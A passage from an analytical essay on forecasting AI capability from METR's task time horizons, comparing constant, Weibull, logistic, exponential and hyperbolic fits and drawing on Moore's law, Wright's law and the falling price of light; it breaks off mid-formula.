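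His best guess is that this share shrinks because developers train models on exponentially growing amounts of relevant data. If both trends are exponential, the failure rate is a power of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase in data divides the failure rate by the same factor. Suppose data grew tenfold a year while the horizon grew 3.3-fold, which is METR's long-run rate. If data growth slowed to fourfold a year, the horizon would double about once a year. If it slowed to 1.5-fold, the horizon would double about every three years.

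Sourbut expects slower growth "quite soon", because developers can't keep expanding their computer-generated practice tasks at the recent pace. He acknowledges that he is uncertain and that the theory doesn't easily explain why models do better when they reason for longer. In its November 2026 evaluations, METR still found exponential growth on some work that a program can check, so his predicted slowdown was not yet obvious there.

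The theory also implies that practice in software won't help much in unrelated fields. Consistent with this, METR (2026) found in a follow-up study that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

Ord's account differs slightly from Sourbut's. If each step carries an independent chance of failure, a model that fails a task could well pass it on the next attempt, whereas a model that lacks a necessary skill will keep failing. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if success depended only on task length and chance, about 60 per cent of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures. In METR's data, 83 per cent were. Models therefore tend to pass or fail the same tasks each time, which favours the missing-skill account.

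### Where a constant failure rate does not fit

If the failure rate were constant, a model's 80 per cent horizon would be about a third (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) of its 50 per cent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. People deviate even more from a constant rate. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant rate would put their success at about 6 per cent on twelve-hour tasks, but it was above 20 per cent.

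Hamilton (2026) therefore fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. He found that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. He took this to mean that a person who gets through the first few minutes of a task rarely fails later, and that people recover from errors better than AI models do.

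Ord accepted this analysis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. The change matters most for people who need reliable results. The table shows the longest tasks that a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours could do at higher success rates, under Ord's original formula and under a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6.

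| Required success | Constant failure rate | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 0.8 seconds |

We can't yet tell from the data which numbers to believe. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's own curve for another seven. Yet Ord notes that the 99 per cent horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. Analysts disagree even about the 80 per cent horizon. After allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, Moss put it at 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against METR's 15. METR staff replied that their curve already accounts for those differences, and Moss conceded that he had misdescribed their method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found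 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's.

κ also can't show on its own whether a model's failure rate changes as it works, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks are fragile, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are robust, with a half-life of eight hours, and the failure rate within each kind is constant. The overall success rate at one hour would be 58 per cent. A single constant failure rate would then predict 34 per cent at two hours, but the mixture gives 45 per cent, because most of the successes at that length come from robust tasks. Anyone looking only at the average would wrongly conclude that models become less likely to fail as they go on. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

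*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the problem is general, since the declining curves in METR's data are compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. The paper then looks for more information in repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant within every task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, however much tasks differ. In the invented mixture, both chances are 45 per cent. If both one-hour runs succeed more often than the single two-hour run does, the failure rate rises within tasks.

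Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model, but he did find evidence of a rising rate for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the evidence for a rising rate was weaker, and it disappeared when he used only tasks that METR had timed with people. Zhao is the preprint's only author and relied heavily on AI assistants for the mathematics. His result also depends on assumptions that can't be tested with METR's data. A rising rate could mean that early mistakes cause later ones, or that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run the same task cut off at several lengths.

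### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

All of these formulas assume a smooth relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 current tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, which they allowed to rise at different speeds but never to fall:

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t).

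Here α is the AI model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. All 26 models share the same f and β.

The fitted curve is nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. So a model that can do two-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to do thirty-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

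To check that the spline wasn't just fitting noise, they estimated it on four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicted results on the rest. It did better than the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual models, the difference was too small to be certain.

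This weakens the claim that every doubling is an equal step. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and o1's was about 40, so most of that tenfold rise was within the flat stretch. It took less improvement than a tenfold rise from 40 minutes to nearly seven hours would. Horizons in the flat stretch are also hard to estimate, because a tiny change in ability changes them a lot.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities, α, without converting them into minutes. Once shifted and stretched to METR's scale, the abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the pair's own improved horizons did. METR's straight line may therefore be a good record of ability at these tasks, measured in log-odds, with labels in minutes that are misleading in places. This supports the psychometric reading of the overall trend, but not of each doubling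 within it.

Nobody knows whether longer tasks will bring more flat or steep stretches. When METR released its current task set, it reported having human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the conversion from time to difficulty is least certain at the task lengths the newest models can handle.

### The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

The Effective Altruism Forum essay also considers what would follow if the horizon were a literal measure of capability. It gives a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so this one upgrade would count as a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The essay rejects that conclusion as absurd.

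This conclusion holds under common adjustments to the horizon, such as dividing every horizon by ten because real work is messier than METR's tasks, or subtracting a fixed number of minutes. These adjustments leave the ratio between the two gains unchanged, but a logarithmic scale changes it. Measured in doublings, the upgrade added 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.5.

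The example is a little unfair, because the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, which would make the gain almost nothing. At an 80 per cent success rate, the step was only about 40 per cent as large as all earlier progress. The essay also has a better-measured example in the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, which was larger than all earlier progress at both success rates. Whenever a quantity more than doubles in one step, that step is larger than all the growth before it.

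That also limits what the argument can prove. In a growing epidemic, the latest doubling adds more infections than all the earlier ones together, and that doesn't make the count wrong. The conclusion about Opus 4.6 seems absurd only to someone who already believes it was a modest upgrade. As the essay concedes, such impressions may themselves be roughly logarithmic, like our perception of brightness and loudness. So the argument counts against treating minutes as a measure of intelligence in the everyday sense, but it doesn't rule out that some important quantity grew that much.

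Labour is one candidate for such a quantity. Employers buy it by the hour, and METR describes the horizon as the amount of human labour that a model can replace at a given success rate. A model that does a programmer's 12-hour job saves the client about two and a half times as much money as one that does a 5-hour job, whether or not it is two and a half times as clever. On this view, minutes are the right unit, and taking their logarithm would hide the growth that matters.

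This argument works best for jobs that can't be divided, because a client could split other jobs into pieces short enough for the older model.

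## Fitting exponential, S-shaped and faster-than-exponential curves

Even if we measure AI progress in minutes of task length, we still have to decide which curve it follows. People who accept all of METR's measurements disagree about whether horizons will keep doubling at a constant rate, level off, or double faster and faster.

### Before the curve bends

Early on, a logistic curve with ceiling L is almost the same as an exponential. When the exponential is at E, the logistic is at E / (1 + E/L). So when the exponential reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic is at E/1.1, which is 9 per cent lower.

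| Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | Logistic is lower by |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

METR can't measure horizons precisely enough to detect a 9 per cent gap. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the gap is about an hour, but the interval reported for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, gives a nearly identical range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR says its intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction. Even if errors of that size were independent, detecting the gap would take about fifty measurements at the same point on the curve.

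Choices in the analysis can also change a horizon by much more than 9 per cent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives to its success curve lower recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent. Excluding METR's public tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because of a few machine-learning research tasks.

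Small errors have a large effect on a fitted ceiling. Suppose the best horizon is 1 hour in one year and 4 hours in the next. The ceiling of a logistic curve through all three years' values then depends on the third year's horizon as follows:

| Third year's horizon | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 28 hours |
| 14 hours | 64 hours |
| 15 hours | 136 hours |
| 15.5 hours | 280 hours |
| 16 hours | None (exactly exponential) |

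Raising the third year's value from 15 hours to 15.5 doubles the logistic curve's ceiling. METR says it doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data because of this sensitivity and because there is no sign of slowing.

### A logistic fit to METR's horizons

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had said that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future, but this fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint came out. On this reading, the steep rise that began with OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024 is the nearly straight middle of an S-shaped curve.

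They acknowledge that data alone can't rule out either curve, so they also propose a process that could produce the bend:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" is the ability a model has without reasoning, and "reasoning" is the quality of its step-by-step thinking, which counts as zero for models not trained to do it. Each follows its own logistic curve over time. The forecast multiplies the two because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes that model much more useful. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

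They also prove a general result about products of logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. Suppose three technologies each double in quality every year and their effects multiply. The product then doubles every four months. It doubles every six months once one technology levels off, and every twelve months once two have. Growth can therefore look roughly exponential for a long time, though it slows as each technology levels off and stops after the third does, unless someone adds another.

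Ge and colleagues report how far each curve was from the measured horizons. The square root of the mean squared error gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
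| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair because they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, and they fitted the curves by different rules. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say the multiplication assumption needs much more validation. The later version, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In the abstract, they still describe their aim as showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, not providing a rigorous forecast.

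### Squared minutes and squared logarithms

The single logistic curve ranks first in that table largely because of how Ge and colleagues measured error. They chose the curve that minimised squared error in minutes, while METR minimised squared error in the logarithm of minutes.

Suppose a curve puts every model at half its measured horizon. For GPT-4, with a horizon of 4 minutes, the error is 2 minutes and its square is 4. For GPT-5, which METR then put at 137 minutes, the error is 68.5 minutes and its square is about 4,700, so GPT-5 has more than a thousand times as much influence on a least-squares fit. If the curve is fitted to the base-2 logarithms of the horizons instead, both errors equal one doubling and count equally.

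A curve fitted to horizons in minutes can ignore most of the record. We can roughly rebuild the logistic curve from two horizons that METR had published at the time, 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August. A straight line between them passes through about 108 minutes on 6 June, the curve's inflection point. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so the fitted ceiling was about three and a half hours. Extended backwards, such a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of around ten seconds instead of several minutes, and GPT-2 one far below a millisecond instead of 2 seconds. These misses add almost nothing to the total squared error when it is measured in minutes.

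A fit in minutes gives the most weight to the horizons that METR knows least precisely, because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional. A factor of two is a couple of seconds for GPT-2 and more than two hours for GPT-5. One could defend this weighting on the grounds that customers care about hours of work, not about proportional errors in the horizons of obsolete models. But a typical miss of 5 minutes is far smaller than the uncertainty in the recent horizons, which suggests that the curve is fitting noise. *How to game the METR plot* reports that only 14 tasks in METR's original set took people between one and four hours, the range in which the horizons of frontier models grew during 2025.

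The errors in the table depend heavily on the fitting rule. The "both exponential" version becomes METR's exponential when γ₂ is set to zero, so its error could not have been larger if Ge and colleagues had fitted both by the same rule. Its error is more than eight times as large because they fitted it to the models' passes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons used for scoring.

### The models that came next

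Seven weeks before the preprint, METR had published a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which the preprint didn't include. That estimate was already above the ceiling of three and a half hours, but its interval started below two hours. Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Opus 4.6, whose estimate is now 12 hours.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR had changed its task set in between. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5's horizon was 55 per cent longer on the new tasks. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about five and a half hours, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about three times the adjusted ceiling. Estimates of horizons that long are unreliable, but a plateau at five and a half hours is no longer credible.

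Scott Alexander uses the fit as a cautionary example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees that every exponential must eventually level off, but says this doesn't tell us when. He thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it, as epidemiologists do when they work out how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. He argues that forecasters who can't do this should by default expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

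Ge and colleagues did propose a process, so Alexander's criticism applies more to their single logistic curve than to their model of base and reasoning ability. But they used the same horizons they were trying to explain to estimate when each ability would level off, so those dates are as sensitive to noise as any other fitted ceiling. To avoid this, they would have needed separate evidence about base models and reasoning, such as how quickly each improves with more training.

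*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares time horizons with the computation used to train models. If the horizon is proportional to C^β, where C is training computation, then halving the growth rate of C doubles the horizon's doubling time. A forecaster could then use companies' spending plans to predict a change in the horizon's growth rate before it appeared in the measurements. The estimate of β is rough because the paper infers most of its horizons from other benchmarks.

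Ge and colleagues are still right that if AI progress comes from a series of technologies that each level off, it will stop unless developers keep finding new ones. A straight line on a logarithmic chart doesn't guarantee that they will. The argument would be easier to test if the paper had specified in advance what counts as a new technology. Without that definition, someone could attribute any further growth to a new technology after the fact.

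### Eight curves and four metrics

A fairer way to compare curves is to fit them to early data and check how well they predict later data. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight curves and four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch compared eight curves. Three were made of straight lines: a single line, a line that could change slope once, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five curved upward by different amounts, from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola. Epoch fitted each curve to the earliest few models, scored its predictions for the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. It then checked whether leaving out a single observation would change which curve predicted best.

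On the three metrics other than WeirdML, progress sped up compared with a single line fitted to data from 2023 onwards, and the pair of lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. For METR's horizon, this means growth since 2023 was faster than a single exponential. But on each metric, several upward-bending curves did about as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch could not identify a single growth law.

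This is better evidence than a close fit to past data, but it has limits. None of the smooth curves could level off, so Epoch did not test for a ceiling. Epoch also decided to separate reasoning models from non-reasoning ones after seeing what had happened, whereas a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to do so because no reasoning models had come out. The test does show that a line fitted to all the data would have underestimated later models on three metrics.

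### Whether progress sped up in 2024

*General capability*, the essay that questioned the ECI's intervals, argues that changes in the tests may have caused the bend in both records. As reasoning models arrived, new reasoning benchmarks were being added to the ECI, and the best models were reaching METR's longer tasks.

Longer tasks can exaggerate a small improvement, because errors add up over many steps. Raising the success rate on each step from 90 to 95 per cent adds 5 percentage points to the score on single-step tasks but 24 on 20-step tasks. A model that improves at a constant rate would therefore gain points faster once it reached the longer tasks. METR fits one slope to short and long tasks alike, which could turn this faster gain into a bend in the time horizon's trend. If so, the ECI and the time horizon don't confirm each other, because they share this distortion.

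The essay finds the same pattern in Epoch's other two metrics. WeirdML is a single test that separates models less sharply, and it shows no bend. The mathematics index combines one older test with newer ones that separate models more sharply, and its bend looks smaller than the ECI's, though the author admits this comparison may be wishful. Epoch explains the WeirdML result differently. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training models for such conditions, so progress there may not have accelerated. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change.

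METR's change of task set shows how large such effects can be. Its estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. The ratio between the two grew 3.6-fold, which added almost two doublings to the measured progress even though neither model had changed.

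Nguyen and Fithian allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with task length, and their ability estimates still matched METR's horizons closely. Uneven difficulty alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the bend. But they assumed that long and short tasks distinguish stronger from weaker models equally well, which the essay disputes.

Progress probably accelerated somewhat in 2024, since developers were changing how they trained models and letting them use more computation per answer, but the size of the acceleration is much less certain. A good test would be to run models from before and after the change on the same set of tasks, with enough tasks at every length that the oldest models don't all score near zero.

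### Hyperbolic fits

In August 2025, a LessWrong post, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, claimed that METR's horizons were heading for infinity. It used the formula

H = A / (T − t)^q,

where H is the horizon, T is the date at which it becomes infinite, and A and q are constants. The author borrowed the idea from physics, where some quantities grow without limit near a critical point such as a phase transition. The best-fitting date depended heavily on q. It was 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2 and 15 November 2026 for q = 3.

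The hyperbola seemed to fit much better than an exponential, but a commenter found a mistake in the code. The author had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors in raw units. This put the exponential at the same disadvantage that METR's curve had in Ge and colleagues' table. When the commenter fitted both to the raw horizons, the exponential had an error of 0.107 and the hyperbola with q = 2 had an error of 0.141. The author checked the result, agreed and put a correction at the top of the post. The dates for q = 1 and q = 2 have since passed, and no model can do tasks of unlimited length.

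The exponential also fit slightly better than a hyperbola in *Think Fast* (2026), which measured the horizons of models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The exponential explained 87 per cent of the variation, the hyperbola 82 per cent, and a straight line in raw minutes 46 per cent. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, the date at which the hyperbola reached infinity varied widely, because it is sensitive to small errors in the latest horizons.

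Milder forms of acceleration are harder to exclude than a hyperbola. Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used METR's newer task results to fit four curves for the growth of AI ability. The curves fitted almost equally well but gave very different average forecasts for when models would reach a 50 per cent success rate on much longer tasks.

| Growth of ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
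|---|---|---|
| Linear (horizon grows exponentially) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Among the three curves that keep rising, forecasts differ by ten months for one-month tasks and by more than two and a half years for 125-year tasks. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data barely changed his initial guess about the date. A METR employee pointed out that data from older models, back to GPT-2, might rule out some of these shapes. Moss added those models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well.

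### Why doubling times might shrink

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects growth to become faster than exponential for reasons that don't depend on any of these fits. If an AI could reliably do projects that would take a person ten years, a constant doubling time of four months would bring it to 160-year projects in another 16 months. But anyone who can manage a ten-year project presumably has most of the skills needed for a longer one, such as making plans, noticing mistakes and keeping records. If later doublings require fewer new skills, they should take less time.

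A comment under the group's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* suggests that this might start only above a certain level of ability. Its example is a programmer who has worked on a complex codebase for a long time and can keep many of its details in mind at once.

In a simple version, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes four months, it and all later doublings together take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 40 months, after which the horizon would be infinite. This curve is a hyperbola with q of about 6.6. It accelerates much more gently than the LessWrong post's curve with q = 2, on which each doubling takes 29 per cent less time.

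The argument is plausible for tasks longer than any human project, but it doesn't show that doublings are already getting easier. Going from a day's work to a month's may require new abilities, such as learning from a project's early results or choosing which problem to work on. METR's recent tests found models weak at tasks that need judgement. Training may also become harder, since a developer can create and check many one-hour exercises for the cost of one that lasts months. These obstacles could make the next few doublings slower even if the AI Futures Project is right about the distant ones.

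GPT-5 provided an early test in August 2025. In a LessWrong thread, *tdko's shortform*, one of the forecasters agreed that progress seemed slower than in *AI 2027*, but said GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the group's central faster-than-exponential path, in which a superhuman programmer arrives in March 2027. That defence is reasonable, but one release can't provide much evidence for the path either.

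### How long a test would take

Suppose the horizon is 12 hours and currently doubles every four months. The table compares a constant doubling time, doublings that each take 10 per cent less time than the one before, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 160 hours, or about a month of work.

| Months from now | Logistic | Exponential | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 hours | 34 hours | 35 hours |
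| 12 | 63 hours | 96 hours | 125 hours |
| 24 | 134 hours | 768 hours | About 5,000 hours |

After six months, the differences between the three curves would be too small to detect, given METR's usual error of a factor of two. After a year, measurements might distinguish the logistic curve from the accelerating one, but probably not either of them from the exponential. After two years, all three would be easy to tell apart.

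A surprising result also doesn't show which part of a forecast was wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher revisited predictions made on 14 January for the whole of 2026. Within weeks, those for software engineering seemed much too conservative. Growth could be faster than exponential, or it could be exponential with a shorter doubling time than the researcher assumed. Distinguishing the two requires results from several more models, to see whether the doubling time keeps shrinking.

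Forecasters can make such tests more informative by publishing a range for each future date, naming the version of the task set, and agreeing to score errors on a log scale. If they don't name the version, a revision like the one that raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent could decide which forecast wins. The ICML paper calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

A longer test also needs longer tasks. To confirm a horizon of 768 hours, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person more than four and a half months of full-time work.

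## What was measured for earlier technologies, and which curves were exponential

METR's record of time horizons covers about seven years, while records for some older technologies cover decades or centuries, long enough to show whether growth stayed exponential. The famous records plot either something people can count, such as the components on a chip, or the cost of one unit of a service, such as an hour of light, rather than how good a technology is.

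### What Moore counted

In 1965 Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made integrated circuits (circuits whose transistors and other components share one piece of silicon). In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he considered how many components a manufacturer should put on a circuit to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes the circuit more likely to come out faulty, so beyond some number the cost per component rises. At the time, that cost was lowest at 50 components per circuit. Moore expected the lowest-cost number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much.

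Moore's law originally described the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based the forecast on a line through five points, from 1959 to 1964.

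When Moore published *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* in 1975, circuit complexity had indeed doubled about every year. But his new chart showed the number of components in complex circuits, whether or not circuits of that size had the lowest cost per component. He split the growth since 1959 into three factors that multiply together.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doubling time |
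|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 3.7 years |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 3.2 years |
| Cleverer circuits and devices, which waste less space | About 100 | 2.4 years |
| All three | About 65,000 | 1 year |

Moore thought that designers had little wasted space left to eliminate and could gain at most another factor of four by doing so. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines to keep getting finer, and those two trends alone would double the component count about every 1.7 years. He suggested that the doubling time might lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

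Moore could measure chip areas and line widths separately from the total he was trying to explain, but Ge and colleagues had no separate measurements of base ability and reasoning.

### From components to computing

A count of components has equal units and a true zero, but hardly anyone buys a computer for its transistor count. Buyers want faster or cheaper calculations for some further purpose. Doubling the transistors may not double the speed of a given program, and a faster computer won't improve a writer's novel if her current one already keeps up with her typing.

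In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated the growth of computer power from performance instead of components. He found that performance had improved since the days of manual computing by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of performance. These figures differ 45-fold, but they represent about 41 and 46 doublings, so the choice of standard changes the average growth rate by only about 14 per cent.

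Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, so the growth was not a single exponential. He also found that prices based on performance had fallen much faster than official statistics showed. A statistician who compares this year's computer with last year's has to adjust for how much more the new one does, or most of the improvement will be missing from the figures.

### The price of light

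Nordhaus had already shown how much can disappear in this way. In the mid-1990s, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 9 kilograms of wood and measured the firelight with a light meter. He then measured the light from a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil.

His unit was the lumen-hour, which is one lumen, a measure of visible light, for one hour. Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives some of his estimates of how efficiently different sources turn energy into light. An open fire produced 0.00235 lumens per watt, the sesame-oil lamp 0.06 and an early gas lamp 0.25. An ordinary 60-watt electric bulb produces about 14, about 6,000 times as much as the fire.

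Our World in Data, a website of long-run statistics, explains that the price of light depends on the cost of the lamp and of its fuel or electricity, as well as on the lamp's efficiency. If a new bulb uses half as much electricity for the same light and the price of electricity stays the same, the energy cost of each lumen-hour halves.

A conventional price index can miss such gains completely. Suppose a household spends a dollar a week on lamp oil and gets 1,000 lumen-hours of light, then switches to electric light and gets 10,000 for the same amount. If the prices of oil and electricity haven't changed, an index that follows the price of each product shows no change, although a lumen-hour now costs a tenth as much. After three such switches, the index would overstate the price of light a thousandfold.

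In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), Nordhaus calculated that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. The error averaged a little under 4 per cent a year, which would be easy to overlook in any single year.

In *Seven centuries of energy services*, Fouquet and Pearson later constructed a similar history for the United Kingdom. They found that light in 2000 cost less than a three-thousandth of what it had in 1800, so the price halved at least every 17 years or so on average. In a radio interview carried by WFDD, Nordhaus described the gains from Babylonian times until 1800 as very modest, followed by an enormous change of pace. The price of light therefore fell roughly exponentially for at most two centuries.

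The lumen-hour works well as a measure of lighting because a light meter can directly compare a wood fire with an electric bulb. But it omits differences such as smoke, colour and fire risk.

They also don't measure what light is worth to people, since the first lamp in a dark room lets somebody read but the twentieth adds very little. According to Fouquet and Pearson, the average person in the United Kingdom used 6,500 times as much light in 2000 as in 1800, while income per person was 15 times as high. Because the price of light had fallen to a three-thousandth of what it was, using that much light cost only about twice as much.

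### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers now use "Moore's law" for a more general claim, that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time:

cost = p₀ e^(−mt),

where p₀ is the starting cost and m is the rate of decline. Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane costs, relates cost to cumulative output x, which is everything manufacturers have produced so far:

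cost = B x^(−w).

Here B is a constant, and each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent.

The laws have different implications for policy. If Wright's law describes cause and effect, a government that subsidises solar panels also makes later panels cheaper, because manufacturers learn from making more of them. If cost depends only on the date, the subsidy does not make later panels cheaper.

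Past data often can't tell the two apart. Suppose cumulative output grows exponentially, so x = A e^(gt). Then t = ln(x/A)/g, and substituting this into Moore's law gives

cost = p₀ (x/A)^(−m/g),

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated all three numbers for 51 products and technologies. For solar modules, m was 0.121 and g was 0.318, which predicts a w of 0.38. Their separate estimate of w was also 0.38.

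We can convert their estimates into more familiar rates.

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Cost halves in | Growth of cumulative output per year | Fall in cost per doubling of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | 45% | 1.2 years | 84% | 47% |
| Transistors | 39% | 1.4 years | 79% | 44% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 5.7 years | 37% | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 18 years | 43% | 5% |
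| Beer | 4% | 19 years | 16% | 15% |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 32 years | 10% | 13% |

Beer and wind turbines became cheaper at nearly the same rate per year. But the cumulative output of turbines grew much faster, so the cost of beer fell about three times as much per doubling of cumulative output. Their relative rates of improvement therefore depend on whether cost is plotted against years or output.

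AI has a similar ambiguity. Developers have increased training computation roughly exponentially, so a trend that depends on computation looks much like one that depends on the date.

### Forecasting from the past

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data on costs and output. The researchers fitted each law to early data and scored its forecasts of later data, a method called hindcasting, which Epoch also used in its test of eight curves. Repeating this from every possible date gives many forecasts from one technology's data.

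Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law in which cost depended only on annual output did worse over short periods. A combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it. The differences between the remaining laws were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies, so the choice of law matters less than which technology is being forecast.

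Forecasts were less accurate further into the future. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew roughly linearly, at about 2.5 per cent a year. The expected error in the cost itself can be much larger than 2.5 per cent. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

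Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained why errors should grow in this way. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it falls by an average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock that is never undone. In the simplest version, the expected squared error is proportional to

K² (τ + τ²/m),

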